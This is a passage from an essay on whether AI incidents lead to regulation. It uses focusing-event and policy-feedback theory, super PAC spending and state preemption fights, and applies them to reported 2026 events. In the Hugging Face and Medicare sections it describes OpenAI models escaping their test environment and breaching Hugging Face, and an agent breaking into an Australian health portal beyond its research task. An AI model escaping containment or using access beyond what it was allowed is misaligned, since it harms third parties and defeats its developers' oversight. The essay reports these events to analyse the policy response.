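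Germany's anti-nuclear movement went from local disputes to changing national policy. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers near the village of Wyhl occupied the site of a planned reactor, together with students who opposed nuclear power in general. Many of the farmers and winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would harm their vines. The utility never built the plant, and the protest helped start a national movement. Germany made its final decision to give up nuclear power 36 years after the occupation, and only after the Fukushima accident.

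## Do accidents and alarming incidents lead to lasting rules?

Many people who expect societies to restrain AI are counting on a "warning shot", an accident like Fukushima that is harmful enough to make governments act but not so harmful that it is too late. Political scientists have studied how governments respond to disasters since the 1980s. They find that a disaster usually draws attention, but that new laws depend heavily on what politicians and campaigners had already prepared.

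### How a focusing event is supposed to work

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984. After interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy, he concluded that policy depends on three "streams" that develop mostly separately. The first is problems, which compete for officials' attention. The second is proposals, which experts and campaigners may have worked out years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. New law becomes possible during a "window of opportunity", when someone joins a problem to a proposal while the politics are favourable. A focusing event such as a disaster makes a problem harder to ignore, but passing a law still requires a proposal and a majority.

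Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his 1997 definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that it could, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much change an event will cause. COVID-19 does not meet the definition, because it spread over weeks and experts had expected a pandemic.

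Opportunities to change policy after a disaster pass quickly. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the contest that follows. Supporters of change present the disaster as proof that existing policy failed and that their proposal would have helped. Opponents try to delay action until people notice what the proposal would cost, which is the third stage of Downs's cycle. An event can break a deadlock, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later as a result. But an event can also change nothing, and DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change. More often, experience of the same problem accumulates over several events.

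### Two disasters that produced laws, and one that did not

Thalidomide, a sedative taken by pregnant women around 1960, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the time the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, mainly over high prices, and opponents had weakened his bill. Less than three months after the story, President Kennedy signed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug worked and stopped them from selling one merely because the agency had failed to object in time.

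The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments are still central to American drug regulation, but they were poorly matched to the thalidomide disaster. They required evidence that drugs were effective, whereas the problem with thalidomide was safety, and the law had required evidence of safety since 1938. The disaster helped pass a bill that Senator Kefauver had written for other reasons, and even then Congress dropped his measures on prices.

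The 2008 financial crisis took longer to produce a law. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. People disagreed about the causes of the crisis, but millions had lost homes or jobs, and Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had already proposed part of the law, a consumer agency for financial products, in 2007. Dodd-Frank has lasted less well than the drug amendments. It left regulators to write several hundred rules, which gave banks years to lobby over them. In 2018 Congress freed many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

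In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, and senators had a bill ready by the spring. The bill won 54 votes out of 100 but needed 60. According to DeLeo and colleagues, school shootings often have this result because the issue is bitterly contested, and each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem, so more attention does not bring agreement. Congress did pass a modest gun law in 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

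These cases suggest four conditions that make a law more likely: a clear cause, identifiable victims, a ready proposal and a body able to act. Sandy Hook had very sympathetic victims and a popular proposal, but a minority of senators could block it. The cause of the financial crisis was disputed, but a majority could still act. Kingdon's theory makes it plausible that having a body able to act matters most, but three cases cannot prove it.

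### April 2026: a warning before any harm

The first big AI alarm of 2026 came from a company's announcement rather than an accident. In April Anthropic said it would restrict a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. The organisations were given access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

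The official response came on 2 June, when President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also asks, but does not require, companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

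A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Its restriction on models of that class had lasted about two months.

### July 2026: the breach of Hugging Face

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack compromised part of the infrastructure that runs the platform. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

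Members of Congress responded within days. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Penalties could reach $20 million a day. Moran had already introduced a bill in late June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

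OpenAI admitted in August that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). In early September, two more representatives proposed that a federal agency write standards for securing AI agents. But none of the main Senate bills had a scheduled vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By mid-September, the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

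The White House acted instead, announcing a second executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

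It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused, because by the time of the accord other incidents had become known, the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and the election was five weeks away.

### The Australian breach that nobody noticed

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending, and it took both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

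| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency keeps for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
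| 24 September | The breach is public by this date | 97 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for new law | 144 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records and later apologised for its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

His government then went further than Washington had. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, compulsory standards for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, independent checks of their models and rapid notification of incidents. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review mattered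 because it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

The government intends to turn the plans into law in 2027 and has not said how large the financial penalties will be. But Australia has followed through on technology rules before. Its online safety commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025.

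### What had changed by December

The incidents had not yet produced a national statute in either country. Trump's orders changed what federal agencies do, and companies changed their commitments under the accord. Congress had not given any agency the power to block a dangerous model, and companies could keep training stronger models.

But the proposals did become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models act against outsiders in ways nobody intended, as happened to Hugging Face and Medicare. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. However, only one Republican had backed the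 draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

The 2026 incidents met some of the four conditions. Their cause was clear once OpenAI admitted responsibility, and proposals were ready. But the victims were a technology company and a statistics portal, so no injured person could testify to Congress. The two countries differed most in their ability to act. Australia's governing party has a majority in the lower house and chooses the prime minister, whereas Congress was divided and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation in mid-September. Australia also has less to lose from regulation, because the leading AI companies are elsewhere. For the same reason, its law could restrict the use of frontier AI in Australia but would have little direct effect on how American companies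 develop it.

The Medicare breach also failed Birkland's test that the public and policymakers learn of an event together and at once. The government did not know about the breach for 12 weeks, so it could not respond. With AI, the developer may be the only one able to detect an incident or identify its cause, so compulsory reporting partly determines whether later incidents can become focusing events. Reporting might also prevent some of them. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in June, it would have had a few weeks to tighten its tests before its models reached Hugging Face.

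### Would a worse incident be enough?

Even serious incidents may not lead to lasting rules if they look small beside AI's benefits. Some people who study AI risk think an incident that killed dozens of people would be alarming enough to justify a pause, while others expect AI to be so valuable by then that it would not. Political rhetoric in 2026 favours the second view. Hendrix reports that Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins". Australia's defence minister, announcing new safeguards, said AI was "not a technology that we can run away from", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

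But a technology's value protects it more from bans than from safety rules. Aviation is very valuable, yet American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Airlines flew other aircraft in the meantime. A government could similarly withdraw one AI model while people used others, which would cost far less than halting frontier development. The aviation case suggests that an AI accident is more likely to stop a particular model than to slow the whole field. The regulators acted only after the second crash, which fits the finding that experience has to accumulate.

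But repeated incidents can also come to seem routine. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions by their own models. Ordinary data breaches are a discouraging precedent. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, but Congress passed no general law on data security in the next five years.

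*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* offers some evidence that the public has become harder to alarm. It compares Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and finds that interest fell significantly in the later two periods. It attributes the drop to the flood of information, misinformation and political division that came with the pandemic. But six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and people may have started looking for news elsewhere. The AI bills of December were stronger than those of July, so repeated incidents have not numbed Congress yet. The election has probably helped too, by changing who will control Congress in January.

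An alarming demonstration may also make governments want the capability for themselves. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme. Trump's June order, as published in the Federal Register (2026), makes it American policy to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities" as well as to improve security. Australia's cybersecurity minister likewise wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before others do. But in May the Australian government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves and should fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

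Governments can also seek a capability while regulating it, as they do with explosives. The risk of a race is probably greatest when an incident shows what AI can do for its owner, as Mythos did. An agent that defies its owner is less attractive as a weapon. The Hugging Face breach showed both what AI can do and that it can defy its owner, so officials could reasonably draw either lesson.

### What would be a fair test

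The incidents of 2026 were too mild to show how governments would respond to a serious one. A fairer test would be an incident in which an AI system, acting against its developer's intentions, killed dozens of people or shut down a region's hospitals for days. Investigators would have to establish the cause within weeks, and the public would have to hear about it promptly. The test would be weaker if a criminal had deliberately used the AI, because politicians could then treat the incident as a crime and leave the developer alone. An attack that killed many thousands would reveal little about whether governments respond to smaller incidents, because almost any government would respond to an attack that large.

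Whether an incident leads to lasting rules also depends on the country. Australia could pass a strict law with little harm to its own industry. The United States is a harder test of whether incidents produce rules, because the leading developers are there. Its legislators now have detailed bills to choose from, so if Congress still passed nothing after such an incident, a lack of proposals would not explain it.

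People who expect warning shots to work should say beforehand what would count as success. A binding limit on training or releasing the most capable models would count if it lasted after public attention had moved on. Hearings, pledges and a new reporting duty would not be enough, because none of them limits frontier development.

Birkland argues that an event's effects are visible within about two years, or by July 2028 for the Hugging Face breach. Even a quick response might take that long to have much effect. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, officials could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply until September 2028. That is at least nine months after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human researchers.

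## How does AI's growth create its own supporters and opponents?

While Congress considers stronger AI laws, the industry keeps gaining investors, customers and employees who would lose something if AI slowed down. It also keeps gaining opponents. Both groups will probably be larger by the time a bill comes to a vote, so delay can change the result even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

### How a policy changes later politics

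Political scientists long treated policies as the result of politics. In the 1980s some of them began to study how policies shape politics, an effect they called policy feedback. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) reviewed their work and described two ways this happens. A policy gives people resources and incentives, which change what they can fight for and what they want. It also gives them information about how the world works and what to expect from government.

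Policies can create their own supporters and opponents. After the American Civil War, Congress made veterans' pensions more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand still better ones. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries at once. Companies with little in common discovered a shared interest and formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to defend it.

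Some policies also become very hard to reverse, because people make commitments that depend on them. American Social Security pays today's pensioners from today's workers' contributions. If President Reagan had replaced it with private savings, one generation would have had to pay for its parents' retirement and its own. Britain's earnings-related pensions were much less developed, so Margaret Thatcher could move people towards private pensions. Pierson called this difficulty in reversing policies "lock-in", and noted that it tends to produce silence rather than conflict, because people stop seeing the alternatives as possible.

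Pierson wrote about government programmes, whereas AI's growth is mostly private. The same mechanisms probably apply, since people make commitments around an industry as they do around a pension, and governments help the industry with tax breaks and land. But Pierson warned that the evidence consisted mostly of persuasive examples, so it is more useful for identifying which groups to watch than for predicting which will win. Feedback should matter most where interest groups are still new, because a small early advantage tends to grow. AI politics fits this description well, since the first large AI super PAC appeared only in August 2025.

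### Who would lose from a slowdown

Shareholders have the most obvious stake in AI's growth. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026), and technology shares fell sharply two days later. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) puts the sell-off in the days after the election at $2.5 trillion. Investors feared both that the new Congress would slow AI and that the industry's huge spending would not pay off, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Nobody knows how much of the fall came from each fear.

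About six in ten American adults own shares, mostly through retirement accounts, so an AI slowdown could shrink the savings of people who told pollsters they wanted one. But most would lose little, because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of shares by value.

The wider U.S. economy also relies on AI investment. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had revised that figure upwards, partly because AI had raised business investment.

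AI investment's contribution to economic growth depends on how fast the investment is rising, not on how large it is. If AI investment starts at 1 percent of GDP and rises by half in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. If it stays at the new level the following year, it adds nothing, and if it falls back to where it began, it subtracts about half a point. This calculation leaves out imported chips, which reduce AI's direct contribution to GDP, and the extra spending of people whose shares have gone up. A law that merely stopped AI investment from rising could therefore slow the economy even if no data centre closed. Since voters put the economy first, a president of either party would notice a half-point change in growth.

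Despite investors' fears, Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected AI spending to be robust in 2027.

Some local governments depend on AI even more. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, gets nearly half of its property tax revenue from them. If the data centres left, the county would have to tax homes more heavily or cut services. This is quite close to Pierson's lock-in, because the county has hired teachers and built schools on the assumption that the money will keep coming. State governments often gain less, as many exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract developers. Three days after the election, Trump offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

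Businesses that rely on AI, and the more than a billion people who use it, are weaker supporters of continued AI development than you would expect from their numbers. A company that has replaced its support staff with AI would be badly hurt if it lost the AI, but if developers stopped training new frontier models, it would keep the models it has and lose only the improvements it was expecting. The same is true of someone who uses a chatbot for homework or medical questions. People who support today's AI will oppose a slowdown mainly if they think it would take away what they already use.

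Companies can encourage that belief because they can talk to their users directly. In 2015 New York's mayor proposed a cap on the growth of services like Uber. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits it said the cap would cause, and the city dropped the plan, though it passed a cap three years later. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill to force its sale or ban it. The calls flooded congressional offices and seem to have annoyed the members, and the House passed the bill six days later by 352 votes to 65. A chatbot that discusses politics with its users would be a much more powerful tool than a message in an app.

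### Who is losing already

Higher electricity bills are among the first losses that people can measure. PJM runs the power grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its independent market monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers paid to secure enough generating capacity for 2025–26. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

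Politicians have responded to this loss first. In late September 2026, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate from January, has named the same problem as a priority. Chow (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win, though so few voters gave AI as the main reason for their vote that it can hardly explain a victory of that size.

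Workers who fear for their jobs could become a much larger group. In the 1970s, new regulations threatened many industries at once, and companies discovered a common interest. AI threatens many occupations at once, so translators, programmers and accountants may do the same. But organising is harder for workers than it was for companies, because people who lose their jobs also tend to lose their union, their colleagues and the ability to strike, and they may scatter into other work.

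Labour's share of the economy is also shrinking. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. AI is surely not the only cause. Still, a falling share gives workers a grievance and leaves them relatively less money to pursue it.

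### Why it matters who loses first

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that some societies block useful technology and others do not because resistance succeeds when it comes from people who stand to lose political power. The usual explanation had been that people resist when they stand to lose income. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who lost their livelihoods to machines, could not stop the change because they had no political power. A group that is sure of keeping its power has little reason to block a new technology, because it can let others get rich and then tax them.

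Their model has a ruler who also owns a monopoly. A rival has a better technology, and the ruler can either allow it or pay a cost, C, to block it. The ruler blocks it if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

Here q is the chance that the ruler keeps power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after allowing it. T is what the ruler can extract from the citizens while in power, P is the monopoly's present profit, and R is the tax the ruler could collect from the rival.

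Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 100, P is 10, R is 30 and C is 5. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, the left side is 0 + 10 − 30, or −20, and the ruler allows the technology. If the ruler instead has a 90 percent chance of staying in power after blocking it but only a 50 percent chance after allowing it, the left side is 40 + 10 − 15, or 35, and the ruler blocks it. The decision changes because the technology now threatens the ruler's power, even though it is worth just as much as before.

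Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and the Russian empire had 501. British landowners expected to lose income from industrialisation but felt sure of keeping political control, so they did not resist. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that industry would bring revolution. Russia changed course only after its defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable it was because of its backwardness. The economists call their explanation of these differences speculative.

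Applied to AI, the model predicts that voters who feel secure in their power will prefer taxing AI and sharing the proceeds to slowing it down. But the model leaves out the possibility of AI killing the people who own and tax it, which is the main reason anyone wants to halt frontier development.

The order of events also matters. If AI replaced millions of office workers in 2028, while governments still depended on their taxes and companies still feared their strikes, those workers could probably win compensation or limits on AI. If AI companies first became the main source of tax revenue and growth, and only then replaced the workers, the workers would have less leverage, and their position would be much closer to that of the Luddites. Promises to share the gains later don't solve this, because the people making them may have no reason to keep them once the workers have lost their leverage.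 Workers would therefore be wise to ask for a share of the companies now instead of an income after automation.

So far, the gains from AI have come before most of the losses, which has favoured the industry. Investors and builders have already gained a great deal, and they are well organised. Most workers still expect AI to take someone else's job, and higher electricity bills, the main early loss, are a problem companies can pay to solve.

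Some people who may lose power to AI are powerful today. Doctors and lawyers control who may practise their professions and could keep AI out of them, although that would restrict AI's use, not its development. Politicians and generals might turn against AI companies they came to see as rivals. But *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a later version of the theory, in which elites block change only when their power is threatened and political competition is limited. Foreign threats can also make them less willing to block it. The United States has competitive elections and a strong rival in China, so it is not an obvious candidate for this kind of resistance.

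### What the super PACs' money did

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

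The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. About 42 percent of it, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher total for Bores's race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in support.

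Bores came second, although the network backing him had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. His loss is therefore weak evidence that the industry's money decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result kept one particular critic out of Congress but did not give Leading the Future a friendlier representative.

The networks then became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and Sledge attributes this to how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in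 the closest races also lost.

Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, has published larger figures that combine AI with cryptocurrency.

| Crypto and AI super PACs, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Total spending | $250 million |
| Primaries: seats where the spending achieved its aim | 80 of 88 |
| General election: competitive races lost, of the 12 called by the next morning | 9 |
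| Money on the losing side of those 12 races | $74.7 million |
| Money on the winning side | $28.3 million |

The figures come from White, in *Election results*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The AI networks spent only $79 million of the total, and little of that went to close races in November, so the losses were mostly crypto's. The groups' excellent record in primaries overstates their influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that they could not have lost the races in which they were undefeated, and a super PAC that backs a popular incumbent will nearly always "win".

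Neither record shows how many votes the money changed. Super PACs choose candidates partly by their chances of winning, and in November a national swing to the Democrats would have defeated many Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Better evidence comes from experiments in which campaigns contact some voters and not others. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They found effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. If this also holds for campaign spending on AI, the networks were right to spend early.

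Campaign money can also work by frightening legislators it is never used against. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and Brown lost. The next year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Fear of being targeted like Brown may have won some of those votes, but election results can't prove it. They also wouldn't show whether legislators had quietly dropped AI bills after watching what happened to Bores.

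The threat looks weaker after November, and Brown has returned to the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The attacks also gave Bores publicity. He said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors could easily replace what it has spent.

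### How companies shape rules without winning elections

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and it seldom requires bribery. As Pierson explains, a government that regulates a complicated industry often needs information and skilled people that only the industry has, and this dependence gives the industry influence over the rules. AI is an extreme case because only people at a few companies have trained frontier models.

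In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts reflect what the experts believed and don't measure how much any rule changed. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue that large technology companies now influence all three of Kingdon's streams, since they define the problems, propose the solutions and affect the politics.

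New York's RAISE Act is a more concrete example. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and companies lobbied Governor Hochul for changes before she signed it in December. The final version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The changes went in the direction the industry had asked for, though Hochul may have had her own reasons for wanting a milder law.

Some influence is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

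Capture is harder when companies disagree, and the two super PAC networks show that AI companies disagree. A legislator who hears from both OpenAI and Anthropic can check each company's claims against the other's. But when AI companies and their investors pay for the two best-funded sides, advocates of a policy that neither side favours, such as an indefinite ban, have much less money.

### The fight over state laws

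The industry's main aim in Washington has been pre-emption, meaning a national law or order that overrides or blocks state rules. Its argument has some merit, because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state, and a small one may not be able to afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules. However, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not. If Congress blocked state laws without passing a strong law of its own, AI would be less regulated than it is now.

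In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt by Republican leaders in November, which also failed. In December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so those laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

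In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next attempt, a draft that offered something in return for freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Auditors would examine the leading developers' models twice a year, and existing federal AI programmes would be written into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trade unions and consumer groups also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

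In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

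After the Democrats' victory, supporters of pre-emption must concede more to get it, but the dispute isn't settled. Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a law that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower pre-emption than the FRONTIER Act. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the need for any bill to survive Trump's veto favours light rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer light rules regardless of the veto.

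The expected seat counts support Londono's point about the veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to have about 56 senators and at most 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to join them. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign a strong bill. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass every year. Mills told Reuters, in the report Claims Journal carried, that legislation was much more likely than people expected.

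Since the industry badly wants federal law to pre-empt state laws, Congress could demand strict national rules in exchange. This would work only if states keep passing laws that companies would accept such rules to escape. States can still do that for now, and Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though a federal standard has become more likely.

### How rules gain defenders

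Feedback can also protect regulation, because once a rule exists, some people earn their living from it and others have already paid to comply. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury pollution from power plants. When the Trump administration reconsidered the legal basis for the rule in 2018, the electricity companies' trade associations asked it to keep the limits because their members had already spent more than $18 billion to meet them. An AI company that has built secure facilities and hired a large testing team might object if a new government excused its competitors from doing the same.

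Agencies can outlast the politics that created them. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The institute survived Trump's return to office under a new name, with less emphasis on safety and more on standards and competitiveness, so its staff were still there when officials became worried about models' hacking abilities in 2026. Pierson describes a similar effect in the 1930s. Sweden's earlier experience of public works helped it create jobs during the Depression, whereas Britain's officials mostly knew how to pay unemployment benefits and so expanded those.

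This makes some modest rules more valuable than they look. A duty to report incidents does not slow AI, but it requires an office to collect the reports, and the office's staff would know a good deal by the time Congress wanted stricter rules. The final RAISE Act, despite its lower fines, created an oversight office within New York's financial regulator. The FRONTIER Act would also give a new profession of independent auditors a reason to defend compulsory audits.

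Those defenders would protect the rules their jobs depend on, but they might not support a slowdown. If developers pay an auditor for each model, the auditor benefits from compulsory audits, but also from a steady supply of new models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A public agency with its own budget would be more independent, if it could hire and keep people who understand frontier models when AI companies offer far higher pay.

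## Can regulators act quickly and competently enough?

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public agency that examines frontier AI, but none of these agencies could yet reliably restrain a developer. Regulators need information, expertise, legal power, money and speed, and lacking one can leave the others with little effect. For example, an agency's experts achieve little if companies may ignore them, and an agency with the power to fine cannot use it against offences it never hears about.

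### Three agencies compared

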